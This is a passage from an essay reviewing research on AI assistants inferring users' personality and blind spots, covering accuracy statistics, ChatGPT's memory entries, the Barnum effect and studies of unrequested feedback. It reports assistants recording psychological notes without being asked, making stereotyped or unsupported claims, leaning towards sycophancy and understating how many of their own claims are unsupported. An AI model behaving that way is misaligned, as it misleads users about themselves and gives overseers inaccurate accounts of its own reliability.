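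In the third version, *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, which means they trained it further on examples of the task. They used the interviews and questionnaire scores of 80 per cent of the participants for training, then tested the model on the rest, about 104 people. They did the training and testing twice. The correlations with self-reports were as follows:

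| Trait | GPT-5 mini, not fine-tuned | GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned (two runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | .16 | .69, .72 |
| Agreeableness | .07 | .63, .63 |
| Neuroticism | −.03 | .42, .40 |
| Extraversion | −.09 | .39, .17 |
| Openness | −.03 | −.09, −.14 |

The gain for conscientiousness and agreeableness is very large, but some of it may not reflect insight into individuals. The participants were firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people recovering from injury or trauma, first-year students and other local adults, and each group answered different questions. If the groups' average scores differ, a model could do well by identifying firefighters and predicting their group's average, even if it couldn't tell a careful firefighter from a careless one. In the same paper, a simpler method reached .58 for conscientiousness after training on only 82 people and did worse with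 414. One would expect this if the method had picked up something as coarse as group membership, though Zhu and colleagues suggest that untuned settings may be responsible.

### Why the results differ

Wright and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both used models without fine-tuning and compared the models' ratings with self-reports. Zhu and colleagues think the difference may be partly due to what participants talked about. Wright's participants could talk about anything, while Zhu's answered set questions about particular events for up to three minutes each. Most people sound shaken when they describe a frightening fire, so their tone reflects the event more than it reflects them.

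The way the researchers prepared the text may also have mattered. In the December version, they removed punctuation and common function words before the models read the transcripts. Standard lists of such words include "not", and removing it from "I am not shy" reverses the meaning. But the 2026 version kept the interviews in conversational form, and GPT-5 mini still did badly, so the text preparation can't be the main reason.

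Short questionnaires are also imprecise. The consistency of the answers in Zhu's sample ranged from .43 for openness to .69 for conscientiousness, where 1 would be perfect. Noise of that size would reduce a correlation of .45 to about .37 for conscientiousness and .30 for openness, but not to zero.

The remaining differences are in the models. Zhu and colleagues used small or inexpensive models and scored each separately, while Wright and colleagues averaged several commercial models, which cancels some of their errors. Newer models may well do better on the same interviews, but mainly at the last step, because even a better model can't use tone of voice that the transcript leaves out.

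The topic of a conversation may affect how much an assistant can learn about the user from it. Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, found that questions written to draw out a particular trait gave more accurate scores than general ones, because people's answers contained more that was relevant to the trait. They also trained models to predict how evaluators would rate the answers themselves, and these predictions correlated with the ratings at an average of .83. Models can therefore learn to judge very well what a text conveys about its writer, but this correlation doesn't show how accurately the text represents the writer.

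*The Effect of Prompt Construct Relevance* (Li, 2026) reports on 133 people who had chatted with a chatbot about what kinds of work interested them. Personality scores drawn from these chats were about as accurate as scores from questions designed to reveal personality. This is more encouraging for assistants, because people seem to reveal a good deal about themselves while talking about something else. However, a conversation about one's ideal job still gives people more room to show their personality than many other conversations do.

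*Personality Auto-Scoring with Large Language Models Using a Realistic Accuracy Model* added Funder's steps to the model's instructions to help it find and interpret relevant behaviour. In 218 job interviews, this brought the model's ratings closer to human raters' than a plain request did, but it made little difference in 303 life-story interviews. One possible reason is that job interviewers ask about specific acts, such as how someone handled a difficult customer, and the instructions tell the model to look for such acts. The model and the human raters also picked out only moderately similar evidence, so they may sometimes have reached the same rating for different reasons.

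None of these studies used months of ordinary requests, which is what an assistant has. *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey, 2026) comes closest. The researchers collected 62,090 real ChatGPT conversations from 668 people and trained models to sort users into three levels of each Big Five trait. The models beat chance in several cases but not all. For extraversion, accuracy was 44 per cent above the baseline in conversations about relationships and personal reflection. If the baseline were one correct guess in three, the models would have been right just under half the time.

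Accuracy reached 61 per cent at best, according to a Euronews article on the research, *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026). The models predicted agreeableness and emotional stability well but did poorly on conscientiousness, which was the easiest trait to predict in Zhu's interviews. Which traits are easiest to predict evidently depends on the kind of text. An assistant could probably infer more than these figures suggest, because Cögendez and colleagues used RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019.

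Desmarais reports that longer histories gave better results. In Zhu's interviews, however, GPT-4.1 mini's ratings correlated best with self-reports when it read only the first 1,000 words of the transcripts, which averaged almost 3,000. This is probably because a longer interview adds more detail about the same few events, while a longer chat history adds new occasions. If so, the variety of a user's history should help an assistant more than its length.

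How much an assistant can learn also depends on the user. Funder cites an analysis by Lauren Human and Jeremy Biesanz in which people differed far more in how accurately others could judge them (a spread of .20) than in how accurately they judged others (.04). The easiest people to judge behave consistently, so acquaintances from different parts of their lives describe them similarly. The analysis concerned human judges, but people who behave less consistently should be at least as hard to judge for an assistant that sees them only at work.

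### What ChatGPT writes down about its users

An assistant can also keep its own notes. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 entries in ChatGPT's memory from 80 users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had requested their data under European privacy law and donated it. The conversations containing these entries included 22,971 user messages, or about eleven for every entry.

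ChatGPT created 96 per cent of the entries without an explicit request. Dash and colleagues worked this out by searching users' messages for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget". The search would have missed requests like "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian", so the true share may be a little lower.

They also found psychological information in 52 per cent of the entries. One recorded that a user feared failure, particularly in major career decisions, and another that a user sometimes felt lonely despite having friends and family. Most of these entries were less intimate. Nearly three quarters contained a wish, preference or goal, and 14 per cent contained an emotion. The researchers' categories cover states of mind, such as intentions and beliefs, but do not include habits like Ruth's.

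Dash and colleagues describe 84 per cent of the entries as directly grounded in what the user had said. This figure is based on overlap in wording between an entry and the user's whole history. When an entry was compared only with the message that triggered it, the figure was 47 per cent. The whole history also included ChatGPT's earlier entries, so a mistaken entry could count as support for a later one.

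They also had another model, GPT-4o, check whether each entry followed from the history. It rated 77 per cent as stated or paraphrased, 14 per cent as logical inferences, 5 per cent as weakly supported and 4 per cent as unsupported. Some of ChatGPT's entries may have been rated too low, since GPT-4o could not see files that users had uploaded. One weakly supported entry said that a user liked Nirvana, but the user had only asked for bands like Nirvana. The user may well be a fan, but could also have been making a playlist for someone else.

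An entry can be fully grounded and still be false. If Ruth tells the assistant that she is easygoing and it records "User is easygoing", the note matches her words but preserves the mistaken belief that makes up half of her blind spot. The assistant will then have this note in front of it when it reads her next harsh draft, and sycophancy, its tendency to agree with users, may make the note harder to override.

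An assistant can't reveal a blind spot by repeating what a user has said, because the user already believes it. No single message states the pattern in Ruth's drafts, so an assistant could find it only by comparing dozens of messages. Anything new it told her would be an inference, which is less reliable than a quotation. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) gave models a few facts about each of 150 invented users and had them write personalised content. Nearly half of what the models treated as known about the users was information nobody had given them. The paper warns that such guesses can build up in an assistant's memory, where they may later look like facts.

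### What self-reports can't show

Nearly all the correlations above are between a model's rating of a person and the person's own. That is reasonable for a researcher who wants to replace a questionnaire, but agreement with the person can't reveal a blind spot. If a model correctly rated Ruth as less agreeable than she rates herself, the difference would count as an error. Fine-tuning on self-reports makes this worse because it trains the model to reproduce people's ratings of themselves.

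The model was probably wrong about the participant with the sociable week, since one week is poor evidence. But even that isn't certain, because the only evidence against the model's judgment is the participant's own answers, and Vazire's research suggests that other people can judge someone's extraversion about as accurately as that person can.

Suppose a model's ratings correlate with self-ratings at .42, and self-ratings correlate with recorded behaviour at .26, as they did in Vazire and Mehl's recorder study. The correlation between the model's ratings and the behaviour could then be anywhere from about −.77 to .99, so researchers can find it only by measuring the behaviour.

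A few recent studies go somewhat beyond comparing models' scores with self-reports. Wright and colleagues found that the scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health. The University of Michigan adds that the scores were related to stress, social behaviour and whether people had received a diagnosis or sought treatment. The scores therefore contain some information about people's lives, though they may add nothing to people's own ratings. The university says researchers don't yet know whether AI could outperform self-reports in predicting major outcomes such as career success.

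*From Tasks to Traits* (2026) recorded 363 people in short online group discussions and had the model Gemini 2.0 Flash rate their traits from the transcripts. The ratings correlated at .20 with intelligence tests, which don't depend on what people think of themselves. For personality traits, the correlations with trait tests ranged from .07 to .20. Trained human raters who read 100 of the same transcripts did slightly worse on most traits, so the low correlations are probably due less to the model than to how little a short discussion reveals.

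The human raters in that study, like those in the study of Funder's model, were strangers reading transcripts, so they can't stand in for a friend who has known someone for years. Zhu and colleagues (2026) call for comparisons with informant reports and behaviour, which would provide the evidence needed.

A study to close the gap would recruit volunteers who had used an assistant for at least a year and would donate their histories. Each volunteer would be rated on a set of specific behaviours by themselves and by three people who knew them in different settings, such as work, home and an old friendship. Researchers would remove the volunteers' descriptions of themselves, such as "I'm easygoing", from the histories, because otherwise a model could score well by repeating them. The model would then rate each volunteer from the remaining history.

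Researchers would measure accuracy against what the volunteers did over the following weeks. Audio recorders like those in Vazire and Mehl's study could capture everyday behaviour. For a habit like Ruth's, researchers could collect the replies that volunteers and their colleagues sent during disagreements at work, and have coders rate the harshness of each without knowing who wrote it. The colleagues' replies are needed for comparison, because everyone in Ruth's office may write harshly when contradicted.

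The main test would be whether adding the model's ratings to self-ratings improved the prediction of behaviour. Researchers would look most closely at volunteers whose friends disagreed with their self-ratings, to see whether the model's ratings matched the recorded behaviour better than the volunteers' own. They should also give some of the histories to human readers, to find out whether any advantage came from the model or from having the record.

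Such a study would be expensive but not enormous. In Vazire and Mehl's study, adding ratings from people close to the participants raised the average correlation with behaviour from .26 to .33. Researchers would need about 170 volunteers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of that size from a model for a single behaviour, roughly twice as many as the 79 students who carried the recorders.

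## How often would its observations be wrong, and would the user notice?

No study has yet measured how accurately an assistant judges its users' habits, but we can still work out how often an assistant with a given level of accuracy would be wrong about one person.

### Ruth's harshness in numbers

Suppose Ruth's assistant rates her harshness at 1.5 standard deviations above average, and Ruth rates it at 0.5 below. The standard deviation is the usual measure of how much people differ from one another. If harshness follows a bell curve, the assistant's rating would make her harsher than about 93 per cent of people, while her own would make her milder than about 69 per cent.

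Suppose also that the assistant's ratings of its users correlate with their true harshness at .4, that users' own ratings correlate with it at .3, and that the two sets of ratings correlate with each other at .3. These figures are invented but in the range that researchers find. The self-ratings of students in Vazire and Mehl's study correlated with the recordings at .26.

The best estimate of Ruth's true harshness is a weighted sum of the two ratings. Call the weight on the assistant's rating *a* and the weight on her own *s*. The two ratings overlap, so the weights have to satisfy two equations together:

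*a* + .3*s* = .4

.3*a* + *s* = .3

Each equation makes the weighted sum reproduce one of the two correlations with the truth. Solving them gives:

*a* = (.4 − .3 × .3) / (1 − .3²) = .31 / .91 ≈ .34

*s* = (.3 − .3 × .4) / (1 − .3²) = .18 / .91 ≈ .20

The estimate is therefore .34 × 1.5 + .20 × (−0.5), or about 0.4 standard deviations above average, which is less than a third of the assistant's 1.5. When ratings are this noisy, a very high one is probably high partly by mistake.

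Ruth's actual harshness could still be some way from the estimate of 0.4. Together the two ratings explain about 20 per cent of the variance in harshness (.34 × .4 + .20 × .3). The other 80 per cent leaves a spread of √.80, or about 0.9 standard deviations, around the estimate. On a bell curve with that centre and spread, Ruth has a 68 per cent chance of being harsher than average and a 26 per cent chance of being more than one standard deviation above average.

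If an assistant told every user with Ruth's two ratings "You are harsher than most people", it would be wrong roughly one time in three. If it told them "You are one of the harshest people around", meaning the top sixth, it would be wrong roughly three times in four. Someone who knew nothing about these users would be wrong half the time with the milder statement and five times in six with the stronger one, so the ratings help only a little.

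The result depends heavily on the assistant's accuracy. This table keeps everything else the same:

| Assistant's correlation with the truth | Best estimate of Ruth's harshness | Chance she is above average | Chance she is more than one standard deviation above |
|---|---|---|---|
| .2 | 0.05 | 52% | 16% |
| .4 | 0.41 | 68% | 26% |
| .6 | 0.77 | 84% | 39% |
| .8 | 1.14 | 97% | 59% |

Friends usually score far below .8. At that level, the assistant could safely tell Ruth that she is harsher than average, but the stronger statement would still be wrong four times in ten.

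By the same arithmetic, Ruth's belief that she is milder than average is even less likely to be right. At a correlation of .4, the chance is only 32 per cent. An assistant can therefore be too unreliable to make a confident statement about someone and still have good reason to doubt what she believes about herself.

### Choosing what to mention

So far the assistant has rated Ruth on one habit chosen in advance. In practice it would look through her history for anything worth mentioning, and the more patterns it checks for, the more false alarms it will produce.

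Suppose a user is exactly average on 50 unrelated habits, and the assistant's ratings of each correlate with the truth at .4. The chance that it rates this user at least 1.5 standard deviations above average is about 5 per cent for any one habit. Over all 50, it would give two or three such ratings on average, and the chance of at least one is 93 per cent. Nearly every user would therefore seem to have some striking trait, even if they had none.

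The assistant could guard against error by pulling each rating towards the average, as in Ruth's case, before deciding what stands out. That works if it knows how reliable each rating is. But some ratings will be based on hundreds of messages and others on a handful, and those based on a handful will vary most by chance. Say a quarter of Ruth's messages are harsh, whoever she is writing to. The chance that at least three out of any four are harsh is about 5 per cent. If she has written four messages to each of 40 colleagues, the assistant will find about two colleagues who seem to make her harsher, purely by chance.

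The assistant is more likely to be wrong when it looks specifically for blind spots, because it is then looking for habits on which it and the user disagree. A large disagreement means that at least one of the two ratings is badly wrong, and the assistant's ratings are only a little more trustworthy than the user's. With 50 unrelated habits and the correlations from Ruth's case, the largest disagreement would typically be one where the assistant rates the user about 1.3 above average and she rates herself about 1.3 below. The best estimate would then be only 0.2 above average, with a 42 per cent chance that she is below average and the assistant has the direction wrong.

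### Errors an assistant is prone to

These calculations treat errors as random, but some errors follow a pattern. For example, assistants fill gaps with stereotypes. *The Personalization Mirage* used a separate model to judge assistants' claims about the invented users. On average, it classed 10.5 per cent of the claims as relying on stereotypes about the user's job or background, and another 31 per cent as having no basis. One task, identifying what stresses the user most, is close to making an unrequested observation, and about 40 per cent of the claims in that task were unsupported.

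An unsupported claim may still be true, and the judge counted such claims as unsupported even when they matched the invented person's full profile. The models also knew only three facts about each user, far less than a year of messages would reveal. But all 12 models made more unsupported claims about people who fitted a stereotype than about people who defied one (44.8 against 37.0 per cent on average). Those who fitted the stereotype are also the people to whom a lucky guess will most often sound like insight.

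Missing context also causes errors. Shang, Cutrell and Marshall (2026), in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, had OpenAI's o1 model read 90 days of meeting transcripts and chats from each of 20 employees of a large organisation. The model rated each person on 92 statements about how they communicate and attached excerpts as evidence. The participants then compared its ratings with their own. One said the "worry" in the excerpts was risk management, which was part of the job. The same participant pointed out that the team chatted informally for five minutes before each recording began, so the model had seen only the formal part. Another said any teammate placed in the same meetings would also have looked dominant. The model also took sarcasm literally and attributed other people's remarks to the person hosting the meeting.

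In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 people inferences drawn from their own ChatGPT histories, and similar mistakes turned up. One participant had pasted in a job description while applying for the job, and the system mistook a detail in it for a fact about them. Another had asked for something once, and the system described it as a pattern of behaviour.

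Missing context can also hide faults. In the study by Shang and colleagues, the model rated people 0.4 points less verbally aggressive than they rated themselves on a five-point scale, and 1.7 points more precise. This is partly because people edit what they write at work, and partly because the system gave low ratings wherever it found no examples of a behaviour. With a fault like Ruth's, an assistant may therefore fail to mention a real problem more often than it invents one.

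Observations can also become outdated. Dash and colleagues quote a ChatGPT memory entry recording that a user relied heavily on its advice because of limited access to doctors and a shortage of money. That would stop being true once the user found an affordable doctor. In a small trial in *The Personalization Mirage*, models updated their notes on two invented users over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's notes grew from about 19 inferences to 125, though the trial probably exaggerates this growth because the instructions told the models to retain earlier notes. It is still worrying that no model withdrew an inference because the user had contradicted it. GPT-5.5, for example, kept "urban professional lifestyle" for a user who later described visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

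Models state guesses as confidently as facts, and they estimate their own reliability poorly. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Piastra and Catellani in which ChatGPT's stated confidence in its personality ratings was a poor guide to their accuracy. In *The Personalization Mirage*, the small model Qwen3-8B classed 13 per cent of its own claims as unsupported, while the judge classed 49 per cent as unsupported. Across the 12 models, those that reported the fewest unsupported claims tended to make the most, though with so few models this pattern could be chance.

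Self-checking was more useful within a single model. Given one of a model's worse responses and one of its better ones, its own audit would identify the worse one between 58 and 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. A company could use these audits to discard a model's weakest observations, but many wrong ones would still reach the user.

### Vague descriptions that seem to fit

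Users may need more protection from these errors than their own ratings suggest. The 18 people in Monteiro and colleagues' study judged 215 inferences about themselves, and rated 77 per cent as accurate and about 16 per cent as inaccurate. That is a much better record than Ruth's case would suggest, partly because many inferences about someone's interests or goals are easier to get right than a judgment of character. But the user's opinion was the only test of accuracy, so the ratings can't reveal a blind spot, and a vague remark that fits everybody could pass as accurate.

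In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) showed how easily people accept such remarks. He gave the 39 students in his introductory psychology class a questionnaire on topics such as their hobbies, reading and ambitions. A week later, he handed each student the same typed personality sketch, with the student's own name on it. Forer had taken most of its 13 statements from a news-stand astrology book. The statements included "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself" and "Security is one of your major goals in life."

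On a scale from 0 to 5, the students rated both the questionnaire and the sketch about 4.3 on average. Only five gave the sketch less than 4. On average, they marked 10.2 of the 13 statements as true. The most critical student accepted five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the questionnaire a 4. When Forer read out the first statement and asked who had something similar, every hand went up and the class burst out laughing.

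Psychologists now call this the Barnum effect, the tendency to accept vague, general descriptions as uniquely true of oneself. In *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* (2024), 85 per cent of 2,269 psychology students rated the effectiveness of a fake online test above the neutral point, and 77 per cent were willing to use it in their future work.

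Dickson and Kelly (1985) point out in their review, *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, that people accept many of the statements because they are true. Nearly everyone is self-critical at times, for example, so it would be unfair to call all these people gullible. Forer explained that people differ in how much of a trait they have, so a statement that they merely have it doesn't show how they differ from others. The students' mistake was to treat statements that fitted them as evidence that the questionnaire worked.

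In most of the experiments Dickson and Kelly review, people rated a description as more accurate when they thought it had been written for them than when they thought it applied to people in general. An assistant's remarks nearly always seem to be written for the user. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of people who repeatedly asked a model for relationship advice, those whose model had a memory felt it was considerably more personalised than those whose model had none. In the older experiments, it made little difference whether a computer or a person produced the description, but none of those computers had worked with the person for a long time, as an assistant may have.

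People also accept favourable descriptions of themselves more readily than unfavourable ones, though they accept unfavourable ones more readily from someone of high status. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) reports a similar preference with AI. People judged fictitious predictions about themselves to be more valid, personalised and reliable when the predictions were positive. Ruth would therefore probably object to a claim that she is harsh, whether or not it was true, and might let a false compliment pass. The assistant could learn much more from her reaction about whether she liked the remark than about whether it was right.

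### Why "100% spot on" is weak evidence

Matšenas and colleagues measured how accurate a model's profiles were and how accurate they seemed. Thirty-three people had 20 short chats with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which asked, for example, how they had handled a recent mistake. The model then scored their Big Five traits from the transcripts. The participants also filled in a standard 50-question personality questionnaire and rated the accuracy of both sets of scores.

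The model's scores correlated with the questionnaire's at between .38 (agreeableness) and .58 (extraversion), so one person's two scores on a trait would differ by about 0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations on average. For agreeableness and extraversion, the two methods also gave different results for the group as a whole. But the participants rated both profiles at about 4 out of 5 and did not reliably find either more accurate. Some may have reasonably felt that both scores were close enough, and 33 people are too few to rule out a modest preference. Still, their ratings did not show which profile to trust when the two disagreed.

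One blogger asked ChatGPT what his biggest blind spots were, based on everything he had ever asked it. He published the answer and called it "100% spot on". ChatGPT had told him that he undervalues his own ideas, cares too much about precision, hesitates to see himself as a leader, is a perfectionist about his writing and stays too long in roles he has outgrown.

The list may well be right, since ChatGPT had his past conversations and mentioned his blog, podcast and profession. But each fault is a virtue taken slightly too far, and many capable professionals would recognise themselves in most of the five. His instant agreement also suggests that some of them weren't blind spots, because someone who already suspects he is a perfectionist isn't blind to it.

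A user's agreement adds little evidence that an observation about her is correct. Suppose, as a rough estimate, that users accept 95 per cent of correct observations and 78 per cent of incorrect ones, the rate at which Forer's students accepted his all-purpose statements. If an observation has a 68 per cent chance of being right before the user hears it, her agreement raises that chance to only 72 per cent. Agreement would be strong evidence only if users rejected most of the wrong observations.

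People also share reports like the blogger's selectively. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) examined Chinese social media posts about using the chatbot DeepSeek to tell fortunes. Many users called its readings highly accurate, sometimes "scarily" so. But people have more reason to post about a strikingly accurate reading than a wrong one, so most wrong ones go unreported. In interviews for *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (2026), users matched vague predictions to events in their own lives. One put off resigning because the prediction agreed with worries they already had.

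The blogger also acted on his list, publishing the post quickly to work on his perfectionism. That did no harm, but a person could leave a job or a marriage because of a description that fits half the population. A better test would have been to mix his list with lists ChatGPT had written for four people in the same profession and see whether he or his colleagues could pick out his.

### Descriptions that change the person's mind

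People who don't notice that a description of them is wrong may come to see themselves as it describes them. Dickson and Kelly report a 1974 experiment in which Delaney and Woodyard gave people astrological profiles that described them as either high or low in dominance and in liking for change. On a personality questionnaire they answered afterwards, those described as high rated themselves higher on these traits than those described as low. The experiment did not show whether they also behaved differently.

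Computers can have similar effects. Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018), in *Dice in the Black Box*, cite an experiment by Costa and colleagues in which false feedback about people's stress changed how stressful they found a difficult task. In their own study, they asked 12 people to write about emotional events while watching a gauge that supposedly used an intelligent algorithm to show how positive or negative the writing was. The gauge moved at random, but the participants' median rating of its accuracy was "slightly accurate".

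Some of the participants had tested the gauge by typing cheerful words to see what it did. Several made excuses for it when it was wrong, and one said "I did not give it enough to work with." Another thought the text was close to neutral, but seemed to believe the gauge's gloomier reading reflected how hard the week had been. A study of twelve volunteers can't show how common this is, but it does show that people can trust a machine's reading of their mood over their own, even though they are in a far better position to know it.

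Springer and colleagues also describe KnowMe, a program by Warshaw and colleagues that wrote a short paragraph about a user's personality from their social media posts. Users hesitated to correct it even when they disagreed, and one said "that's who the system says I am". KnowMe at least analysed what they had written, so some of this deference may have been justified.

People don't always believe what they are told about themselves. In *The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025), smartwatch users who were certain of how they felt trusted their feelings over readings that contradicted them, although readings that suggested a worse state sometimes worried them. *Through the Looking-Glass* (2024), a review of research on algorithmic feedback, says the effect of such feedback depends partly on whether people think it reflects something about them or something external, such as a software update. Ruth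 can't easily blame the software for an observation about her character, and she has probably never measured her own harshness, so she may be easier to persuade about her harshness than about how she slept.

### Checking a claim against the messages

Defenders of unrequested observations have a good reply to much of this, which is that an assistant can be specific where Forer's statements were vague. It can tell Ruth that she writes more sharply to people who have contradicted her, and show her the messages. She can then check whether they are sharp, whether she wrote them and whether anything else explains them.

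Forer's own results support this reply. He concluded that people are more easily misled when they judge a sketch as a whole than when they judge its statements one by one. Dickson and Kelly cite a study by Dana and Fouke in which people often had no trouble telling true from false feedback when it was specific. They also describe work by Greene, who asked students whether a general sketch described them as unique individuals. The students said it was accurate but would fit their classmates just as well. So people can notice that a description is generic if someone prompts them to consider who else it would fit.

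Asking for evidence also improves what models write. In *The Personalization Mirage*, models made unsupported claims about 42 per cent of the time in ordinary tasks. When the same models were asked to list what they could infer and link each inference to a fact, the judge found between 0.7 and 4.6 per cent of their inferences incorrect. Part of that drop must come from the easier task, since a model listing inferences can stop when it runs out of evidence, while a model describing someone's flat has to include details such as furniture even if it has no evidence for them.

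Most of the evidence that users can use such links comes from Shang and colleagues. With the excerpts in front of them, participants rejected the model's rating in 142 of 411 reviews, often for reasons only they could have known. They replaced their own rating with the model's in 31 reviews and settled on something in between in another 42. One participant saw examples of tense exchanges and remembered having felt uneasy at the time. Another decided that the model was right about how much they talked. In these cases, the excerpts may have revealed real blind spots, or people may have deferred to a machine, as KnowMe's users did. Shang and colleagues had no ratings from the participants' coworkers, which could have helped distinguish the two.

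Quotations can mislead as well. Someone who is curt in 2 per cent of 1,000 messages has written 20 curt messages, and an assistant that quotes the worst five will look convincing. One of Shang's participants complained that a single example of worry had pushed every rating for worry to the maximum. Another asked whether there were 75 short messages and only one or two long ones. Any such evidence needs that kind of count. For Ruth, the assistant would have to count all her replies to people who contradicted her, say how many were harsh, and do the same for her other messages. It would also need to show her some of the mild replies, because she is unlikely to search a year of drafts for them herself.

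Even a fair count supports only a claim about the messages. Ruth can confirm that 18 of her 22 replies to people who contradicted her were harsh, compared with 6 of her 90 other replies, but she can't tell from her drafts alone whether she is harsher than most people.

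## Do people want to be told, and does being told help them?

Suppose Ruth's assistant is right that 18 of her 22 replies to people who contradicted her were harsh. Most people say they would want to know something like this. In *"Just Letting You Know..." Underestimating Others' Desire for Constructive Feedback*, Abi-Esber, Abel and colleagues (2022) asked 721 adults to imagine three of ten awkward situations at work, one of which was sounding rude in emails. On average, those who imagined making the mistakes rated their wish to be told at 7.66 out of 10, while those who imagined noticing them in a colleague guessed that the colleague's wish to be told would be 6.16.

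Onlookers' guesses were furthest off for the more serious mistakes, such as rude emails, aggressive questions and interrupting a client. People wanted to hear about these almost as much as about lesser mistakes such as a sweat-stained shirt (7.55 against 7.78), but onlookers expected them to want this much less (5.34 against 6.97). The gap was about the same whether participants imagined a stranger or a close friend.

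It is easy to welcome imaginary criticism, so the same paper also tried the real thing. Fifty pairs of students who were friends, roommates or partners joined a video call, and one in each pair thought of something to tell the other, such as driving recklessly or being too private. The receivers learned the topic in two or three words, and 86 per cent said they would choose to hear the rest. Only 48 per cent of the givers would have chosen to speak. The receivers' average rating of the feedback's value went from 7.09 beforehand to 6.61 afterwards, a fall small enough to be chance. (The paper describes the change as a slight rise, which its own averages contradict.)

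Francesca Gino, one of the paper's four authors, has been accused of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. Her three co-authors audited this paper and state in Many Co-Authors' *Living #5* (2023) that she did not collect or analyse any of its data, and that they found nothing that would change how to interpret the results.

The main limit on these findings is the kind of feedback involved. Abi-Esber and colleagues deliberately chose problems that the person didn't know about, could fix and would benefit from fixing. Their participants did not have to consider that the criticism might be mistaken. If Ruth's emails are rude, she might very much want to know, but she might be much less willing to hear it from an assistant that is wrong one time in three.

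### Why people keep quiet

People rarely get the criticism they say they want. In a pilot study by Abi-Esber and colleagues, researchers with lipstick, chocolate or red marker on their faces handed out surveys on a campus. Of the 155 people who said they had noticed, four told the researcher. Many of the others said they kept quiet because they didn't want to seem rude or embarrass the researcher. Only 3 per cent of the comments mentioned that speaking up might have helped her.

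Psychologists call this reluctance to pass on bad news the MUM effect, a name Rosen and Tesser coined in 1970 from "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, asked students to imagine that they had accidentally seen a close friend's exam mark and that the friend then asked about it. On a seven-point scale, their reluctance to share the mark averaged 5.44 for a fail and 2.27 for a pass. It made no difference whether the friend asked in person, by text or by email. Fear of distressing the friend predicted the reluctance far better than fear of being blamed.

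In an older experiment, *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979), researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in five European cities. When the message was important, finders returned fewer of the cards that carried bad news, except in Madrid. The finders didn't know the recipient and wouldn't have to watch anyone read the card, so people must be avoiding more than an awkward conversation.

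Some of the fear of being honest is exaggerated. Levine and Cohen (2018), in *You can handle the truth*, randomly assigned people to be honest, kind or conscious of how they communicated in every conversation for three days, or to imagine doing so. Honesty was more pleasant and did less harm to relationships than people expected. In a later experiment, people gave honest negative feedback to someone close to them, and again overestimated how badly the other person would react. Chicago Booth's *People can handle the truth (more than you think)* reports that the researchers concluded that avoiding honesty may be a mistake.

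These experiments show that people are too pessimistic about how such conversations will go, but a conversation can go better than expected and still do more harm than saying nothing. The speakers also knew their listeners well, and could presumably soften or drop a remark if the listener looked upset.

Le, Chee and colleagues (2025), in *Expressed and Perceived Honesty Benefits Relationships Even When Couples Are Not Accurate*, studied criticism between people who know each other very well. In 214 couples, each partner privately wrote down something they wanted the other to change, then had six minutes to discuss it. Observers compared what each person wrote with what they said. When people were more honest, or their partners thought they were, the couples reported greater well-being and satisfaction, and the partner was more motivated to change. Some benefits appeared three months later.

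The researchers did not assign couples to be honest or dishonest, so happier couples may find honesty easier. They also used only topics that people were willing to raise, which leaves out the most explosive ones. Honesty here meant saying what one had privately written, so a man who told his wife she was lazy could count as honest even if he was wrong.

Honesty doesn't always help, either. *Harnessing the benefits of honesty* (Le and Chopik, 2025) reviews evidence that it can damage relationships when it hurts someone needlessly, as when a guest admits to disliking the cooking. The cook can no longer change the meal. Ruth can't change the emails she sent last spring, but she can still change her next one.

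### Advice that nobody requested

Research on unrequested advice is much less encouraging. Landis, Fisher and Menges studied nearly 900 workers: staff at three British marketing agencies, employees in the Netherlands and Americans recruited online. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Tainted suggestions* (2021), the workers tended to think that people who gave advice on request wanted to help, and that people who volunteered it were serving themselves. Neither friendship with the adviser, nor having many colleagues in common, nor the adviser's position in the office network reduced this distrust.

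This can be consistent with the finding that people want to be told, because the researchers asked different questions. Abi-Esber and colleagues asked whether people wanted information, while Landis and colleagues asked what people thought of the person who supplied it. Someone can be glad to learn that her emails sound rude and still wonder why a rival told her. Landis and colleagues also studied recommendations about what to do, and an observation need not recommend anything. But most listeners would hear a suggestion to be gentler in "You get harsh when people disagree with you."

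In *Advise with Permission?*, people rated volunteered advice above advice given after they had declined it. For a highly personal task, though, they were less inclined to use volunteered advice than advice they had agreed to hear.

### Would it be news?

Even a welcome observation may be something the person already knows, though researchers have long doubted that people know how others see them. *What can a looking glass reflect?* (Suppes and Iyengar) summarises decades of work in which people were bad at predicting what others thought of them, particularly what specific individuals thought.

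Much of that work did not separate knowing how others see you from assuming that they see you as you see yourself. If Ruth thinks she is funny, she will probably assume that her friends think so too, and if they do, her guess will be right even though she has learned nothing from them. *Meta-Insight* (Carlson, Vazire and Furr, 2011) collected people's ratings of themselves, their guesses about how others rated them, and the others' actual ratings. The guesses predicted the actual ratings better than the self-ratings alone could. People therefore had some idea of where their reputation differed from how they saw themselves, both with new acquaintances and with people who knew them well.

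In *Knowing More Than We Can Tell*, Bollich, Rogers and Vazire (2015) asked people directly whether their views of their own traits were biased, and found that people had some awareness of their biases. Someone who knows that she rates her patience too highly may still not lower the rating, because she doesn't know how far off it is or doesn't think about the bias until someone asks.

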